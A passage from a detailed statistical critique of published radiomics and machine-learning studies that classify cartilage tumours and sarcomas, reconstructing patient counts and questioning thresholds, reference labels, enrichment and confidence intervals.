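| Model calls it ACT | 20 | 7 | 27 |
| Model calls it enchondroma | 3 | 97 | 100 |
| Total | 23 | 104 | 127 |

The researchers counted an empty result as an enchondroma, so Specialist's 97 correct enchondroma classifications include five in which it found no tumour.

The bootstrap interval of 67% to 96% is close to the Wilson interval for 20 of 23 (68% to 95%) and the exact one (66% to 97%), and it is a sound estimate of the uncertainty due to chance. At the upper end, the model would miss four of every 100 ACTs, and at the lower end 33. Patients whose ACTs were missed would be diagnosed with enchondroma. At the Glasgow centre where Coke and colleagues work, specialists discharged patients with simple enchondromas and kept the more worrying tumours under review, so a patient with a missed ACT there would get no follow-up scans.

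How much that matters depends on how often an ACT becomes dangerous. Coke and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of such tumours monitored without surgery and counted five malignant transformations among 1,584 patients. Most of the studies mixed enchondromas with ACTs, and surgeons removed some of the more suspicious tumours, so the true rate for ACTs could be higher. *Wait, scan and then?* (de Rooy, Donker and colleagues, 2026) compared scans taken at least four years apart in 119 patients in the Netherlands with painless, unaggressive-looking cartilage tumours. The tumour was stable or regressing in 89% of them, and none became high-grade.

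At the lower end of the interval, the software would miss one in three ACTs. If ACTs are dangerous enough to be worth finding, a clinic could not use it to decide whom to discharge. If they are nearly harmless, telling them apart from enchondromas matters less, and so the software is less useful.

The seven false alarms matter too. The interval for specificity, 87% to 97%, means the model would wrongly flag between three and 13 of every 100 enchondromas. Those patients would face repeat scans and possibly an operation. De Rooy and colleagues cite complications such as infection, fracture and pain in up to 4% of operations.

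None of these figures, including the interval, accounts for how the researchers set the threshold, labelled the tumours and selected the scans, or for the use of scans from only one centre.

### A threshold chosen on the scored cases

At the obvious threshold of 50%, Specialist counts a tumour as an ACT if most of its labelled voxels do. It found 74% of the ACTs this way, or 17 of 23 (derived). Joham and colleagues then used an ROC curve of the pooled predictions to find the threshold with the best F1 score for ACT. The best range was 9% to 14.4%, so a tumour counted as an ACT if roughly a tenth of its labelled voxels did. Sensitivity rose to 87%, a gain of three patients. The same procedure raised the radiomics model's sensitivity from 57% to 87%, or from 13 patients to 20.

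Cross-validation kept each scan out of the training of the network that classified it, but the study used every scan both to choose the threshold and to calculate the score. A threshold chosen this way fits chance features of these patients. If one ACT has 15% of its voxels labelled as ACT, a threshold just below 15% classifies it correctly, but a borderline ACT at another hospital may have only 8%, and the same threshold would miss it.

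Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured how much studies of a depression questionnaire overestimate sensitivity when the cut-off is chosen from their own data. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, about 10% of whom had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. From it they drew 1,000 artificial studies of each of several sizes and chose the best cut-off separately for each study. In studies of 100 people, the chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21, and sensitivity came out 6.4 percentage points too high on average. The excess was 4.9 points with 200 people and 1.8 points with 1,000. When every study used the same cut-off, fixed in advance, the average error was close to zero.

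An artificial study of 200 people had about 20 with depression, close to the 23 ACTs in Graz. If the bias were the same, the 87% would fall to about 82%. This is only a rough guide, because Levis and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, whereas the Graz researchers maximised the F1 score. The best thresholds in Graz still look unstable. Scout has the same design as Specialist and trained on many of the same scans, yet its best range was 49% to 65%.

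The 74% sensitivity at the untuned threshold may be too low, because a network that sees few ACTs in training tends to predict the more common label. Lowering the threshold is a reasonable correction for that. The true sensitivity probably lies between the two figures, and the exact confidence interval for 17 of 23 is 52% to 90%. Joham and colleagues could have avoided tuning and testing the threshold on the same patients by setting it separately in each round of cross-validation, using only patients not scored in that round. They say others can easily repeat the tuning as new scans arrive, which is true, but testing it would also require new scans.

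### Labels that come from the scan itself

In Graz, the reference standard was the MRI scan itself. A trained researcher made each diagnosis from it and an orthopaedic oncologist checked the result. They called a tumour an ACT if it met any one of four criteria:

- a size above 4.9 cm
- deep scalloping, meaning that the tumour had eroded more than two thirds of the thickness of the bone's outer shell from the inside
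- swelling in the nearby marrow
- a reaction in the membrane around the bone

The software then received the same scan and had to reproduce the diagnosis. Its input contained everything that had determined the label.

Size did most of the work. Of the 23 ACTs, ten had deep scalloping, two had marrow swelling and none had a membrane reaction. Even if no tumour had two of these signs, they account for only 12, so at least 11 ACTs (derived) got their label from size alone. The typical ACT measured 54 mm and the typical enchondroma 14 mm. (These are probably medians, since means of 54 and 14 would give an overall mean of 21 mm, and the paper gives 17.)

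No enchondroma in the study could be larger than 4.9 cm, because the rule would have classified it as an ACT. Measuring size alone would therefore have identified at least 11 of the 23 ACTs with no false positives, and checking the other three criteria as well would have identified all 23. The model's 87% measures how well it reproduces this checklist, and it may do so largely by responding to size. Total energy, a group of radiomics features that separated the tumours well, adds up squared brightness over the whole tumour and so grows with its volume. Joham and colleagues interpret it as a sign of water in the tissue, which may also be true.

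They argue that the software recognises more than size, because it correctly outlined even ACTs shorter than 5 cm, such as those at the top of the fibula. But a correct outline shows only that the software found the tumour. Its sensitivity for small ACTs alone, or its results on enchondromas and ACTs of similar size, would be more persuasive.

The choice of size limit also affects how many tumours are counted as ACTs. In *Prevalence and characteristics of benign cartilaginous tumours of the knee joint*, Woltsche, Smolle and colleagues (2023) studied the knee patients from whom the Graz scans came and found ACTs in 0.05% of people scanned. Stomp and colleagues had earlier reported 0.4%, an eightfold difference that Woltsche and colleagues attribute to the earlier study's 2 cm size limit.

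As in the Graz study, label and input overlap in *Grading chondroid tumors through MRI radiomics* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reports an AUC of 0.967 for telling enchondroma from chondrosarcoma in 120 patients. All 28 chondrosarcomas had a tissue diagnosis, but none of the 92 enchondromas did. The researchers accepted these as enchondromas on criteria that included no scalloping of the long bones and no change on X-rays over two years. Location also helped separate the groups, because 81 of the enchondromas and none of the chondrosarcomas were in the hand or foot. A model that had learned only to recognise small bones would therefore have scored well.

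### One centre and three possible answers

All the Graz scans came from one radiology centre, and the researchers used only one type of image, of the knee or shoulder. Joham and colleagues did no external validation and warn that the model may have overfitted to their data.

They also point out that the dataset contains no confusing findings such as plasmacytoma, a tumour of blood-forming cells that can resemble other bone lesions. In the knee study, for example, Woltsche and colleagues started with patients whose scan reports mentioned a cartilage tumour, then reviewed the images and removed 25 (derived) because the abnormality lacked the typical features or was something else, such as dead bone. A clinic would have to run the software on scans that nobody had sorted in this way.

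More important, the dataset has no high-grade chondrosarcomas. Specialist can answer enchondroma or ACT, and Scout can add that there is no tumour, so the software cannot correctly classify the cancer that doctors most need to find. De Rooy and colleagues write that since the World Health Organization stopped classing ACTs of the limbs as cancers, doctors have worried less about separating them from enchondromas and more about separating both from higher-grade chondrosarcomas, which need wide surgery.

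### What enrichment does to the predictive value

The researchers included every available ACT but only some of the enchondromas, so ACTs were much more common in the study, at 18% of tumours, than in the group from which the scans were drawn. The study's positive predictive value therefore does not hold for that group. The table applies the study's sensitivity and specificity to the full group of 744 patients with cartilage tumours.

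| | Study | Source group |
|---|---|---|
| ACTs | 23 | 23 |
| Enchondromas | 104 | 721 |
| Share with ACT | 18% | 3.1% |
| ACTs flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Enchondromas flagged | 7 | 49 |
| Positive predictive value | 74% | 29% |

The 49 comes from multiplying 721 by 7/104. Fewer than one flag in three would be right, instead of three in four. The specificity estimate is also subject to chance. Across its interval, with everything else unchanged, the positive predictive value would range from 18% to 48%.

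It is more reasonable to assume that specificity would hold here than in many enriched studies, because the researchers picked the enchondromas at random rather than choosing unusually clear ones. The number of ACTs is less certain. The source group combines 651 knee patients with the 93 shoulder patients described by Woltsche, Smolle and colleagues (2023) in *Prevalence and characteristics of benign cartilaginous tumours of the shoulder joint*. The two earlier papers list 22 ACTs in the knee and eight in the shoulder, a total of 30 rather than 23. With 30, the positive predictive value would be about 35%.

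The published predictive value of 74% applies only to scans that contain a tumour. Scout correctly cleared 86% of the controls, or 68 of 79 (derived), so the other 11 would go on to Specialist. Any of these that Specialist called an ACT would be further false alarms, not included in the 74%.

Joham and colleagues suggest that such tools could one day screen scans for both tumours. In the knee study, 651 of the 44,762 people scanned had a cartilage tumour. If Scout flagged 11 of every 79 healthy scans, it would raise about 6,100 false alarms in this group while finding about 625 tumours, nearly all of them harmless enchondromas. About one flagged scan in 11 would show a tumour.

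### No ACT taken for a tumour-free scan

The paper emphasises that neither Scout nor Specialist classified a scan with an ACT as tumour-free (0 of 23), and calls this reliable detection. The true miss rate could still be as high as 13% by the rule of three (3/23), or 12% by the exact calculation, which is about one ACT in eight.

The size criterion probably helped Specialist avoid missing any ACTs. The model did worse on small tumours, and the five that Specialist failed to find were all enchondromas. Most ACTs were large by definition, which made them the easiest tumours to see. The 2 cm limit that Stomp and colleagues used would have put many smaller tumours in the ACT group, and Specialist might then have missed some.

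### The case for the Graz design

Joham and colleagues call their work a pilot study and acknowledge most of these limits, including the small number of ACTs, the single centre and the lack of tissue diagnoses. They consider well-defined MRI criteria a valid alternative to biopsy for labelling tumours, because a biopsy can miss the most informative part of a tumour.

There is good evidence that tissue diagnosis is unreliable here. In *Reliability of histopathologic and radiologic grading of cartilaginous neoplasms in long bones* (2007), nine specialist pathologists and eight specialist radiologists each graded the same 46 tumours as benign, low-grade or high-grade. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.44 among the pathologists and 0.35 among the radiologists. Both groups did worse on tumours that later proved to be high-risk. Miwa, Hayashi and colleagues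 (2026), in *“Radiological Grading” for Preoperative Assessment of Central Cartilaginous Tumors*, cite a study in which the biopsy agreed with the final diagnosis in 83% of chondrosarcomas of the long bones but only 36% of those in the pelvis.

The radiologists agreed with one another even less than the pathologists did, so these figures are at least as much a reason to doubt imaging labels as tissue labels. *Enchondroma versus Low-Grade Chondrosarcoma in Appendicular Skeleton* (Ferrer-Santacreu, Ortiz-Cruz and colleagues, 2012) compared diagnoses based on symptoms and scans with biopsy results. On biopsy, five of 15 supposed enchondromas were low-grade chondrosarcomas, the older name for ACT, and only four of eight supposed chondrosarcomas were confirmed. Doctors had biopsied only some of the supposed enchondromas, presumably the more doubtful ones, so the error rate among all of them is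 probably lower.

Even a flawed tissue diagnosis has one advantage for testing software, because the pathologist's errors come from a microscope and not from the scan that the software reads. Years of follow-up would be better still, and the Graz group has some. *Follow-up analysis of lesion characteristics of enchondromas and atypical cartilaginous tumours* (Woltsche, Smolle and colleagues, 2024) tracked 182 tumours from the same source group with repeat scans. Nine of the 11 ACTs grew, compared with 47 of 171 enchondromas (derived). The imaging labels therefore give some indication of how a tumour will behave. Size could explain part of the difference, because the researchers counted any change of 1 mm as growth, which is a much smaller relative change in a 54 mm tumour than in a 14 mm one. Only one of the 11 patients with an ACT had surgery, and the tissue confirmed the diagnosis.

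### An AUC of 0.987 from 66 patients

Mendi, Batur and Çay (2026), in *The radiomics fingerprint of cartilage tumours*, avoid the problem with labels because pathologists made every diagnosis from tissue. They studied 35 enchondromas and 31 ACTs that surgeons at a hospital in Ankara had removed. The tumours were much closer in size, averaging 38 mm for enchondromas and 44 mm for ACTs. Size alone would give an AUC of about 0.71 (derived, assuming sizes follow a normal curve). Their best radiomics model had an AUC of 0.987, with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 97%.

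The design has other weaknesses. Surgeons had operated because the diagnosis was uncertain, so the study has no plain enchondromas like those common in the Graz source group, and 47% of its patients have ACTs. The researchers trained four types of model on 70% of the patients, tested them on the rest and highlighted the one with the highest AUC, which led by 0.04. Choosing a model by its test results favours one that did well by chance, and choosing a threshold that way has the same problem.

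The remaining 30% is about 20 patients. If nine had an ACT and 11 an enchondroma, they would form 99 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair would change the AUC by 0.01. Mendi and colleagues give an interval of 0.976 to 0.999 for the AUC, far narrower than the 0.79 to 0.96 that Joham and colleagues report from 127 tumours. Mendi and colleagues' interval for sensitivity, 86% to 93%, is also too narrow. Even if all 31 ACTs had been in the test set and the model had found 28, the exact interval would be 74% to 98%.

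## Retroperitoneal sarcoma on CT: 89 patients, about 13 in the smaller group

In *A CT-based radiomics classification model for the prediction of histological type*, Arthur, Orton and colleagues (2023) studied sarcomas of the retroperitoneum, the space at the back of the abdomen. They trained radiomics models on 170 patients who had surgery at the Royal Marsden Hospital in London, then tested them on 89 patients from an international trial. The Graz and Ankara researchers did not test their cartilage models on patients from other hospitals. In the 89 trial patients, the AUC was 0.928 for telling the two most common tumour types apart and 0.882 for predicting grade.

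The two types are liposarcoma, a cancer of fat, and leiomyosarcoma. Surgery is the main treatment for both, but the type affects which drugs a patient might have first, and the grade affects whether treatment before surgery is worth considering. Doctors usually learn both from a core needle biopsy. These tumours are large and vary widely inside, so a biopsy can under-grade them. Of the 170 Royal Marsden patients, 50 had a grade from both the biopsy and the removed tumour. The two grades disagreed in 28 patients, and the biopsy grade was too low in 27 of those.

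Newer data from a prospective registry of 894 patients show the same pattern (Borghi, Fiore and colleagues, 2025, *Accuracy of histology and malignancy grade between preoperative biopsy and surgical specimens*). The biopsy matched the surgical specimen on tumour type in 87.7% of patients, and on grade in 98.9% of grade 1 tumours, 62.1% of grade 2 and 40.2% of grade 3.

### From brightness to a probability

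Radiologists and researchers outlined each tumour by hand on every slice of the CT scan. Software then computed 105 features of the tumour's shape, brightness and texture, and measured how much of the tumour fell into each of four brightness bands. The borders between the bands were −50, 19 and 228 Hounsfield units, a scale of CT brightness on which water is 0 and fat is well below 0.

Two more people outlined 30 of the tumours again, and the researchers dropped every feature that changed too much from one person's outline to another's. The models are logistic regressions, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. The type model uses six features. The one with the largest weight is the share of the tumour between 19 and 228 units, and a larger share raises the predicted probability of leiomyosarcoma. The grade model uses nine, and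 its most important feature is the brightness that only the brightest tenth of the tumour exceeds.

### Working back to the counts

For the type model, Arthur and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.923, a specificity of 0.829, a positive predictive value (precision) of 0.480, a negative predictive value of 0.984 and an accuracy of 0.843. Of the 89 patients, 13 had leiomyosarcoma and 76 had liposarcoma. A reader can rebuild the two-by-two table from these numbers.

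If leiomyosarcoma is the condition to be flagged, a sensitivity of 0.923 means the model flagged 12 of the 13 cases and missed one. The figure does not match liposarcoma, because 0.923 × 76 is 70.1, and 70 of 76 is 0.921. A specificity of 0.829 means the model cleared 63 of the 76 liposarcomas and wrongly flagged 13.

| | Leiomyosarcoma | Liposarcoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls it leiomyosarcoma | 12 | 13 | 25 |
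| Model calls it liposarcoma | 1 | 63 | 64 |
| Total | 13 | 76 | 89 |

As a check, the derived table gives 12/25 = 0.480, 63/64 = 0.984 and 75/89 = 0.843, which match the other three ratios.

The method often works even when a paper omits the group sizes, because small groups can produce only a few fractions. In a study of 89 patients, a sensitivity of 0.923 requires a group of 13 or a multiple of 13. If there were 26 leiomyosarcomas, the model would have found 24, and a precision of 0.480 would mean 26 false alarms among the other 63 patients. Specificity would then be 0.587 instead of the reported 0.829, so the group must have had 13 patients. This calculation needs three decimal places, because a sensitivity printed as 0.92 could also have come from 11 of 12 or 23 of 25.

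The model separates grade 1 tumours from grade 2 and 3 tumours. Sixteen of the 89 patients had no recorded grade, which leaves 40 with grade 2 or 3 and 33 with grade 1. A sensitivity of 0.800 means the model classified 32 of the 40 correctly, and a specificity of 0.848 means it did so for 28 of the 33.

| | Grade 2 or 3 | Grade 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts grade 2 or 3 | 32 | 5 | 37 |
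| Model predicts grade 1 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 40 | 33 | 73 |

The predictive values match the published 0.865 and 0.778. Accuracy comes to 60 of 73, or 0.822. The published figure is 0.823, but the difference is too small to change any count.

### Thirteen patients

The 92% sensitivity is 12 of 13 patients, and its exact 95% interval runs from 64% to 99.8%. A reader could mistake it for a figure based on all 89 patients, such as 82 of 89, which would have an interval of 84% to 97%. The 76 liposarcomas count only towards specificity, which has an interval of 73% to 91%.

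The AUC depends on the same 13 people. It is the share of the 988 pairs of one leiomyosarcoma and one liposarcoma in which the leiomyosarcoma scores higher, so a single leiomyosarcoma with the lowest score instead of the highest would lower it by 0.077. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the AUC is roughly 0.83 to 1.

Arthur and colleagues give no confidence intervals, explaining that the usual ones would not be valid because their method selects its own features. That is a good reason to distrust intervals computed on the training patients, but it does not apply to the 89 test patients, who played no part in the selection. The threshold could still make an interval for the test patients misleading, because the researchers set it at the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. If they located that point on the test patients, the 92% is probably too high, as in the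 depression-screening simulations by Levis and colleagues.

More patients would be hard to find. A 5-point margin would require 138 leiomyosarcomas, or about 945 patients at the same mix of tumours. STRASS, the trial that supplied the test cohort, took more than five years to recruit 266 patients, and only 89 of them had the right tumour type and a usable scan.

The model was right for 75 of the 89 patients, an accuracy of 84%. Calling every tumour a liposarcoma would have been right for 76 patients, or 85%.

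### When half the flags are wrong

A precision of 48% means that 13 of the 25 patients the model flagged as having leiomyosarcoma had liposarcoma. If a flag only prompts a pathologist to take a second look at the biopsy, finding 12 of 13 leiomyosarcomas is well worth 13 unnecessary second looks. If the flag decides the treatment, the 13 errors are much more serious.

According to the Anticancer Fund's *Preoperative chemotherapy for retroperitoneal sarcoma patients*, everyone in the chemotherapy group of STRASS 2, a trial of chemotherapy before surgery, has doxorubicin. Patients with leiomyosarcoma also have dacarbazine, and those with dedifferentiated liposarcoma, the more aggressive form, have ifosfamide instead. If doctors chose the second drug from the model's answer alone, 13 of the 25 patients given dacarbazine would have the wrong tumour for it. The interval for the precision is 28%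 to 69%, so the true share of wrong choices among patients given dacarbazine could be from about three in ten to seven in ten.

Leiomyosarcomas made up 15% of the test cohort but 31% of the training cohort. At 31%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 71%.

The radiologists who first reported the Royal Marsden scans gave no diagnosis for 59 of the 170 patients, whereas the model has to answer every time. They named leiomyosarcoma 25 times and were right 23 times. Counting both types, they were right in 109 of the 111 cases where they gave an answer (derived). As Arthur and colleagues stress, the radiologists correctly identified only 43% of leiomyosarcomas, but they gave no diagnosis for the other 57%. A fairer comparison would let the model abstain when its probability is close to the threshold, and then count how often it was right about the rest.

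Biopsy is also a strong alternative to the model for identifying tumour type. *Diagnostic accuracy of percutaneous biopsy in retroperitoneal sarcoma*, a 2019 study of 239 patients in Milan and Birmingham, calls a biopsy diagnosis of leiomyosarcoma or dedifferentiated liposarcoma "highly reliable". Arthur and colleagues suggest using the model alongside tissue, or when a biopsy is impossible or unsuccessful. Patients without a successful biopsy may well have unusual tumours, and Arthur and colleagues did not test the model on them separately.

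### Is the model better than a biopsy at grading?

The case for the grade model looks stronger because biopsies often get the grade wrong. The Institute of Cancer Research's *AI twice as accurate as a biopsy at grading aggressiveness* (2023) compares the model's 82% with 44% for biopsy, but the two figures measure different tasks. The 44% is the share of biopsies (22 of 50) that gave exactly the right grade out of three, while the 82% is the share of tumours that the model correctly classified as either grade 1 or grades 2–3.

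Most of the 28 biopsy errors confused grades 2 and 3. In 18, the biopsy gave grade 2 for a grade 3 tumour, and in one it gave grade 3 for a grade 2 tumour. The other nine patients had a biopsy grade of 1 and a higher grade after surgery. Scored as the model was, on separating grade 1 from grades 2 and 3, biopsy was right in 41 of 50 patients (82%), the same as the model. The two figures come from different patients, and only 29% of the Royal Marsden patients had a biopsy grade on record, so this does not prove that the two are equally good, but it does remove the evidence that the model is twice as good.

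The model might still be useful if it caught tumours that the biopsy had under-graded. To find out, researchers would need to take the patients with a biopsy grade of 1 and count how many of the under-graded ones the model flagged. In the Royal Marsden group that would be nine people.

A doctor could not rely on the grade model's probabilities either, because in a calibration test they differed strongly from the observed grades. The type model passed the same test, but with only 13 leiomyosarcomas the test could have detected only a large error.

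### Splitting the groups again

Doctors want to know the grade of a particular type of tumour, but dividing patients by type and grade leaves few in each group. At most 13 leiomyosarcomas in the test cohort had a grade. Even if the model had graded all 13 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 21%. Only seven patients had grade 3 tumours, so Arthur and colleagues could not test their model for separating grade 3 from the lower grades. That model's AUC in the training cohort was at most 0.733.

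The STRASS 2 trial accepts leiomyosarcomas of grade 2 or 3 but generally requires grade 3 for dedifferentiated liposarcoma (Cardona, 2025, *Trial Spotlight*). A model that only separates grade 1 from higher grades cannot apply the liposarcoma rule, because it does not distinguish grade 2 from grade 3.

A model can also do much worse on one tumour type than its overall figure suggests. Tirotta, Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of diagnostic accuracy of preoperative CT-based radiomics in primary retroperitoneal sarcoma*, built their own CT models from 100 patients. Their AUC for telling liposarcoma from leiomyosarcoma was 0.94, close to the earlier result. For grade, the AUC was 0.74 overall, but 0.87 among the 64 liposarcomas and 0.61 among the 36 leiomyosarcomas. With 22 high-grade and 14 low-grade leiomyosarcomas, a rough interval for the 0.61 runs from 0.42 to 0.80, which includes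 chance (0.5).

The type model may have an easy subgroup too. Some liposarcomas contain visible areas of abnormal fat, which a radiologist can recognise without software. In the test cohort, 59 of the 89 scans showed little visible difference between the types, which leaves about 30 that did. If those 30 were all liposarcomas and the model classified them correctly, it also classified 33 of the other 46 liposarcomas correctly. Its specificity was then 72% on the hard cases, compared with 83% overall.

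### Eight centres, including the developers' own

Arthur and colleagues' study has several strengths that most studies of these tumours lack. It addresses a question that clinicians ask, and the type model's AUC barely fell between the training and test cohorts. The test patients came from eight centres in Europe and the United States, and 154 of the 170 training scans came from patients' local hospitals, which had their own scanners and settings. A model trained on such varied scans is less likely to depend on the characteristics of one scanner.

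Spaanderman and colleagues note in a footnote that one of the eight centres was the Royal Marsden. The researchers removed anyone who was in both cohorts, but testing on patients referred to the same hospital and treated by the same specialists is not fully external. Separate results for the other seven centres would show whether this mattered, though the 13 leiomyosarcomas average fewer than two per centre.

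Some of the tumour grades used as labels may also have come from biopsies, which would make them less reliable. The reference standard was pathologists' examination of the removed tumour, but the paper also states that for patients treated before surgery the researchers used the baseline scan and histology. Baseline histology would normally mean a biopsy. In the test cohort, 46 of the 89 patients had radiotherapy before surgery. If this applied to them, about half of the test grades came from biopsy, the procedure whose grading errors motivated the study. That might partly explain why only 8% of the test cohort had grade 3 tumours, compared with 34% of the training cohort.

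### Work since 2023

The Institute of Cancer Research announced in 2023 that the next phase would test the model in the clinic on patients with suspected retroperitoneal sarcoma. As of December 2026, no results from that test appear to have been published. Other groups have mostly trained new models on stored scans, an approach that Spaanderman and colleagues found in almost all the studies they reviewed.

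Pasquali, Iadecola and colleagues addressed the STRASS 2 question directly in *Radiomic features of primary retroperitoneal sarcomas* (2024). They used CT scans from 116 patients in Milan to identify those with leiomyosarcoma or grade 3 dedifferentiated liposarcoma, and reached an AUC of 0.806 with no outside validation. Their reported ratios are consistent with 40 such patients and 76 others. At a low threshold, the model found 36 of the 40 but also flagged 35 of the 76 (both counts are derived). At a high threshold, it flagged 31 patients, 20 of them correctly, and missed the other 20 high-risk patients. Neither threshold would be safe for choosing who gets chemotherapy.

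Later studies have concentrated on separating well-differentiated from dedifferentiated liposarcoma, which biopsy does poorly. Borghi and colleagues found that 44 of 172 tumours that biopsy had classified as well-differentiated were dedifferentiated. *CT-based radiomics nomogram for differentiating dedifferentiated liposarcoma from well-differentiated liposarcoma* (2025) included 114 patients. *Component-based CT radiomics for preoperative differentiation of well-differentiated and dedifferentiated retroperitoneal liposarcoma* (2026) included 97, of whom 40 had the dedifferentiated form, and its researchers made no sample-size calculation because the disease is so rare. Both studies were retrospective.

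It is also not yet known whether chemotherapy before surgery helps these patients. STRASS 2 has a planned enrolment of 250 people, and Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at chemotherapy before surgery for retroperitoneal sarcoma (STRASS 2)* lists August 2027 as the end of recruitment.

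## Reported figures that do not fit the number of patients

Arthur and colleagues' ratios convert into whole numbers of patients. Their study appears in a performance table by Spaanderman and colleagues, who chose, among studies with external test patients, the 20 that best followed two sets of guidelines. Four other entries, all from before 2025, are harder to convert. In some, the ratios contradict one another or fit fewer patients than the table lists. In two, the confidence interval for the AUC is far narrower than the number of patients allows.

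### One responder out of five

Peeken, Asadpour and colleagues (2021), in *MRI-based delta-radiomics predicts pathologic complete response*, tried to predict whether radiotherapy before surgery, with or without chemotherapy, had killed almost all of a tumour. They counted patients as responders if less than 5% of the cells in the removed tumour were still alive. They computed 105 radiomics features per type of image from MRI scans before and after the treatment, and trained models on the differences between the two. The training patients came from Seattle and the test patients from Munich.

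Spaanderman and colleagues list 53 test patients, an accuracy of 0.86, a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.95. These ratios do not fit 53 patients. The Munich group had 59 people, five of them responders. Of the 59, 53 had a contrast-enhanced T1 image, 49 had a T2 image and only 43 had both. The model with the best AUC needs both images, and the ratios fit 43 patients, with the model finding 1 of 5 responders and correctly classifying 36 of 38 non-responders (both counts derived). The ratios would also fit 42 or 44 patients, but 43 is the number with both images. Spaanderman and colleagues copied the figure of 53 correctly from the original paper's abstract.

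An accuracy of 37 out of 43 is worse than the trivial rule of calling every patient a non-responder, which is right for 38 of the 43.

| Rule | Responders found | Non-responders wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using both images | 1 of 5 | 2 of 38 | 86% | 57% |
| Model using T2 images only | 2 of 5 | 1 of 44 | 92% | 69% |
| Calling everyone a non-responder | 0 of 5 | 0 of 38 | 88% | 50% |

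Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a rule that ignores the scan scores 50% however rare responders are. The counts for the T2 model are also derived, and they match its published balanced accuracy of 0.69 and F1 score of 0.50. In plain accuracy, the T2 model classified only one more of its 49 patients correctly than a rule that calls every patient a non-responder, which would score 90%.

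Peeken and colleagues warn that accuracy is unreliable with so few responders, because a model that cannot tell responders from non-responders can still score highly. They hope such models will identify patients who need more treatment before the operation. The model using both images would put 40 of the 43 patients in that group, so following it would be almost the same as intensifying treatment for everyone.

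Five responders are also too few to rank the models. The model using both images had the higher AUC, 0.75 against 0.65 for T2 alone, but the T2 model identified more responders. Moving one responder from the highest score to the lowest would change either AUC by 0.2. Tumour volume before treatment, a single measurement, had an AUC of 0.70.

### Ratios that contradict each other

Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel CNN-Deep Learning Clinical-Imaging Signature for Assessing Pathologic Grade and Prognosis*, combined neural network analysis of MRI scans with clinical information to separate low-grade from high-grade soft-tissue sarcomas. They tested the model on two sets of stored scans, from 125 and 44 patients, and prospectively on 12 new patients, six in each grade group. Prospective tests are rare in this field. Spaanderman and colleagues found only two among the 20 studies in their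 table.

For the 12 patients, the review gives an accuracy of 0.667, a sensitivity of 0.667 and a specificity of 1.000. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the number of positive and negative patients, so it could equal the sensitivity here only if there were no negative patients. With six patients in each group, a sensitivity of 4/6 and a specificity of 6/6 give an accuracy of 10/12, or 0.833.

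The larger groups have the same problem. For the 125 patients, the listed accuracy of 0.840 is impossible because it is higher than both the sensitivity (0.835) and the specificity (0.794). The only split that reproduces those two ratios is 91 and 34, which gives an accuracy of 0.824. For the 44 patients, the ratios fit 21 of 25 and 14 of 19, which gives an accuracy of 0.795, not the listed 0.750.

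In all three groups, sensitivity and specificity fit the number of patients, but accuracy does not. One simple explanation is that accuracy was calculated at a different threshold from sensitivity and specificity. The review may also contain a copying error, since its table gives an AUC of 0.860 for the 125 patients, while the abstract of the original paper gives 0.834.

The derived counts also make it unclear which tumours "sensitivity" refers to. The three retrospective groups, including the 185 training patients, had 128 high-grade tumours in total. If the 91 and the 25 patients behind the sensitivities all had high-grade tumours, only 12 of the 185 training patients could have had one. The sensitivity is much more likely to be for low-grade tumours. If so, the 0.667 means that the model missed a third of the low-grade tumours, rather than a third of the high-grade ones, and recognised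 all six high-grade tumours.

The difference between 4 of 6 and 6 of 6 matters less with so few patients, because the exact 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from 22% to 96% for 4 of 6 and from 54% to 100% for 6 of 6. In *Ultrasound radiomics-based dynamic nomogram to predict histologic grade in soft tissue sarcoma*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues have since used a larger prospective group of 70 patients, enrolled at three centres during 2024, for an ultrasound-based grading model.

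### An interval for the AUC

The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson methods apply to a share of patients, so they do not apply to the AUC, which is the share of responder–non-responder pairs that the model ranks correctly. These pairs are not independent, because each patient belongs to many of them. If one responder happens to score lower than every non-responder, all of that patient's pairs are ranked wrongly.

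James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula in 1982 that allows for this. With A for the AUC, n₁ for the number of patients with the condition and n₂ for the number without it, the standard error is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)}

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random patients with the condition both score higher than one random patient without it. Q₂ approximates the chance that one random patient with the condition scores higher than two random patients without it. Both assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores. A rough 95% interval is A ± 1.96 × SE.

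Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *MRI-based radiomics signature for pretreatment prediction of pathological response to neoadjuvant chemotherapy*, studied osteosarcoma, the most common cancer that starts in bone. Patients usually have chemotherapy before surgery, and doctors learn how well it worked only when a pathologist examines the removed tumour. Spaanderman and colleagues list the study's AUC as 0.842, with an interval of 0.793 to 0.883, for 34 test patients from three centres.

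The listed sensitivity (0.739) and specificity (0.909) fit 17 of 23 patients with the condition and 10 of 11 without it. For groups of these sizes, Q₁ is 0.727, Q₂ is 0.770 and A² is 0.709. The three terms in the square brackets are then 0.133, 0.399 and 0.608. Their sum divided by 253, the number of pairs, is 0.0045, and the square root is 0.067. The interval runs from 0.71 to 0.97, almost three times as wide as the published one. If the 11 patients were instead those with the condition, it would be wider, from 0.68 to 1. An interval as narrow as the published one would require roughly 290 patients.

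Treating the 253 pairs as 253 independent patients, which means dropping the last two terms in the brackets, gives about the published width. The Wilson interval for a share of 0.842 among 253 patients is 0.792 to 0.882, and both limits are within about 0.001 of the published ones. This may be a coincidence, because repeated runs of the model could also produce a narrow interval.

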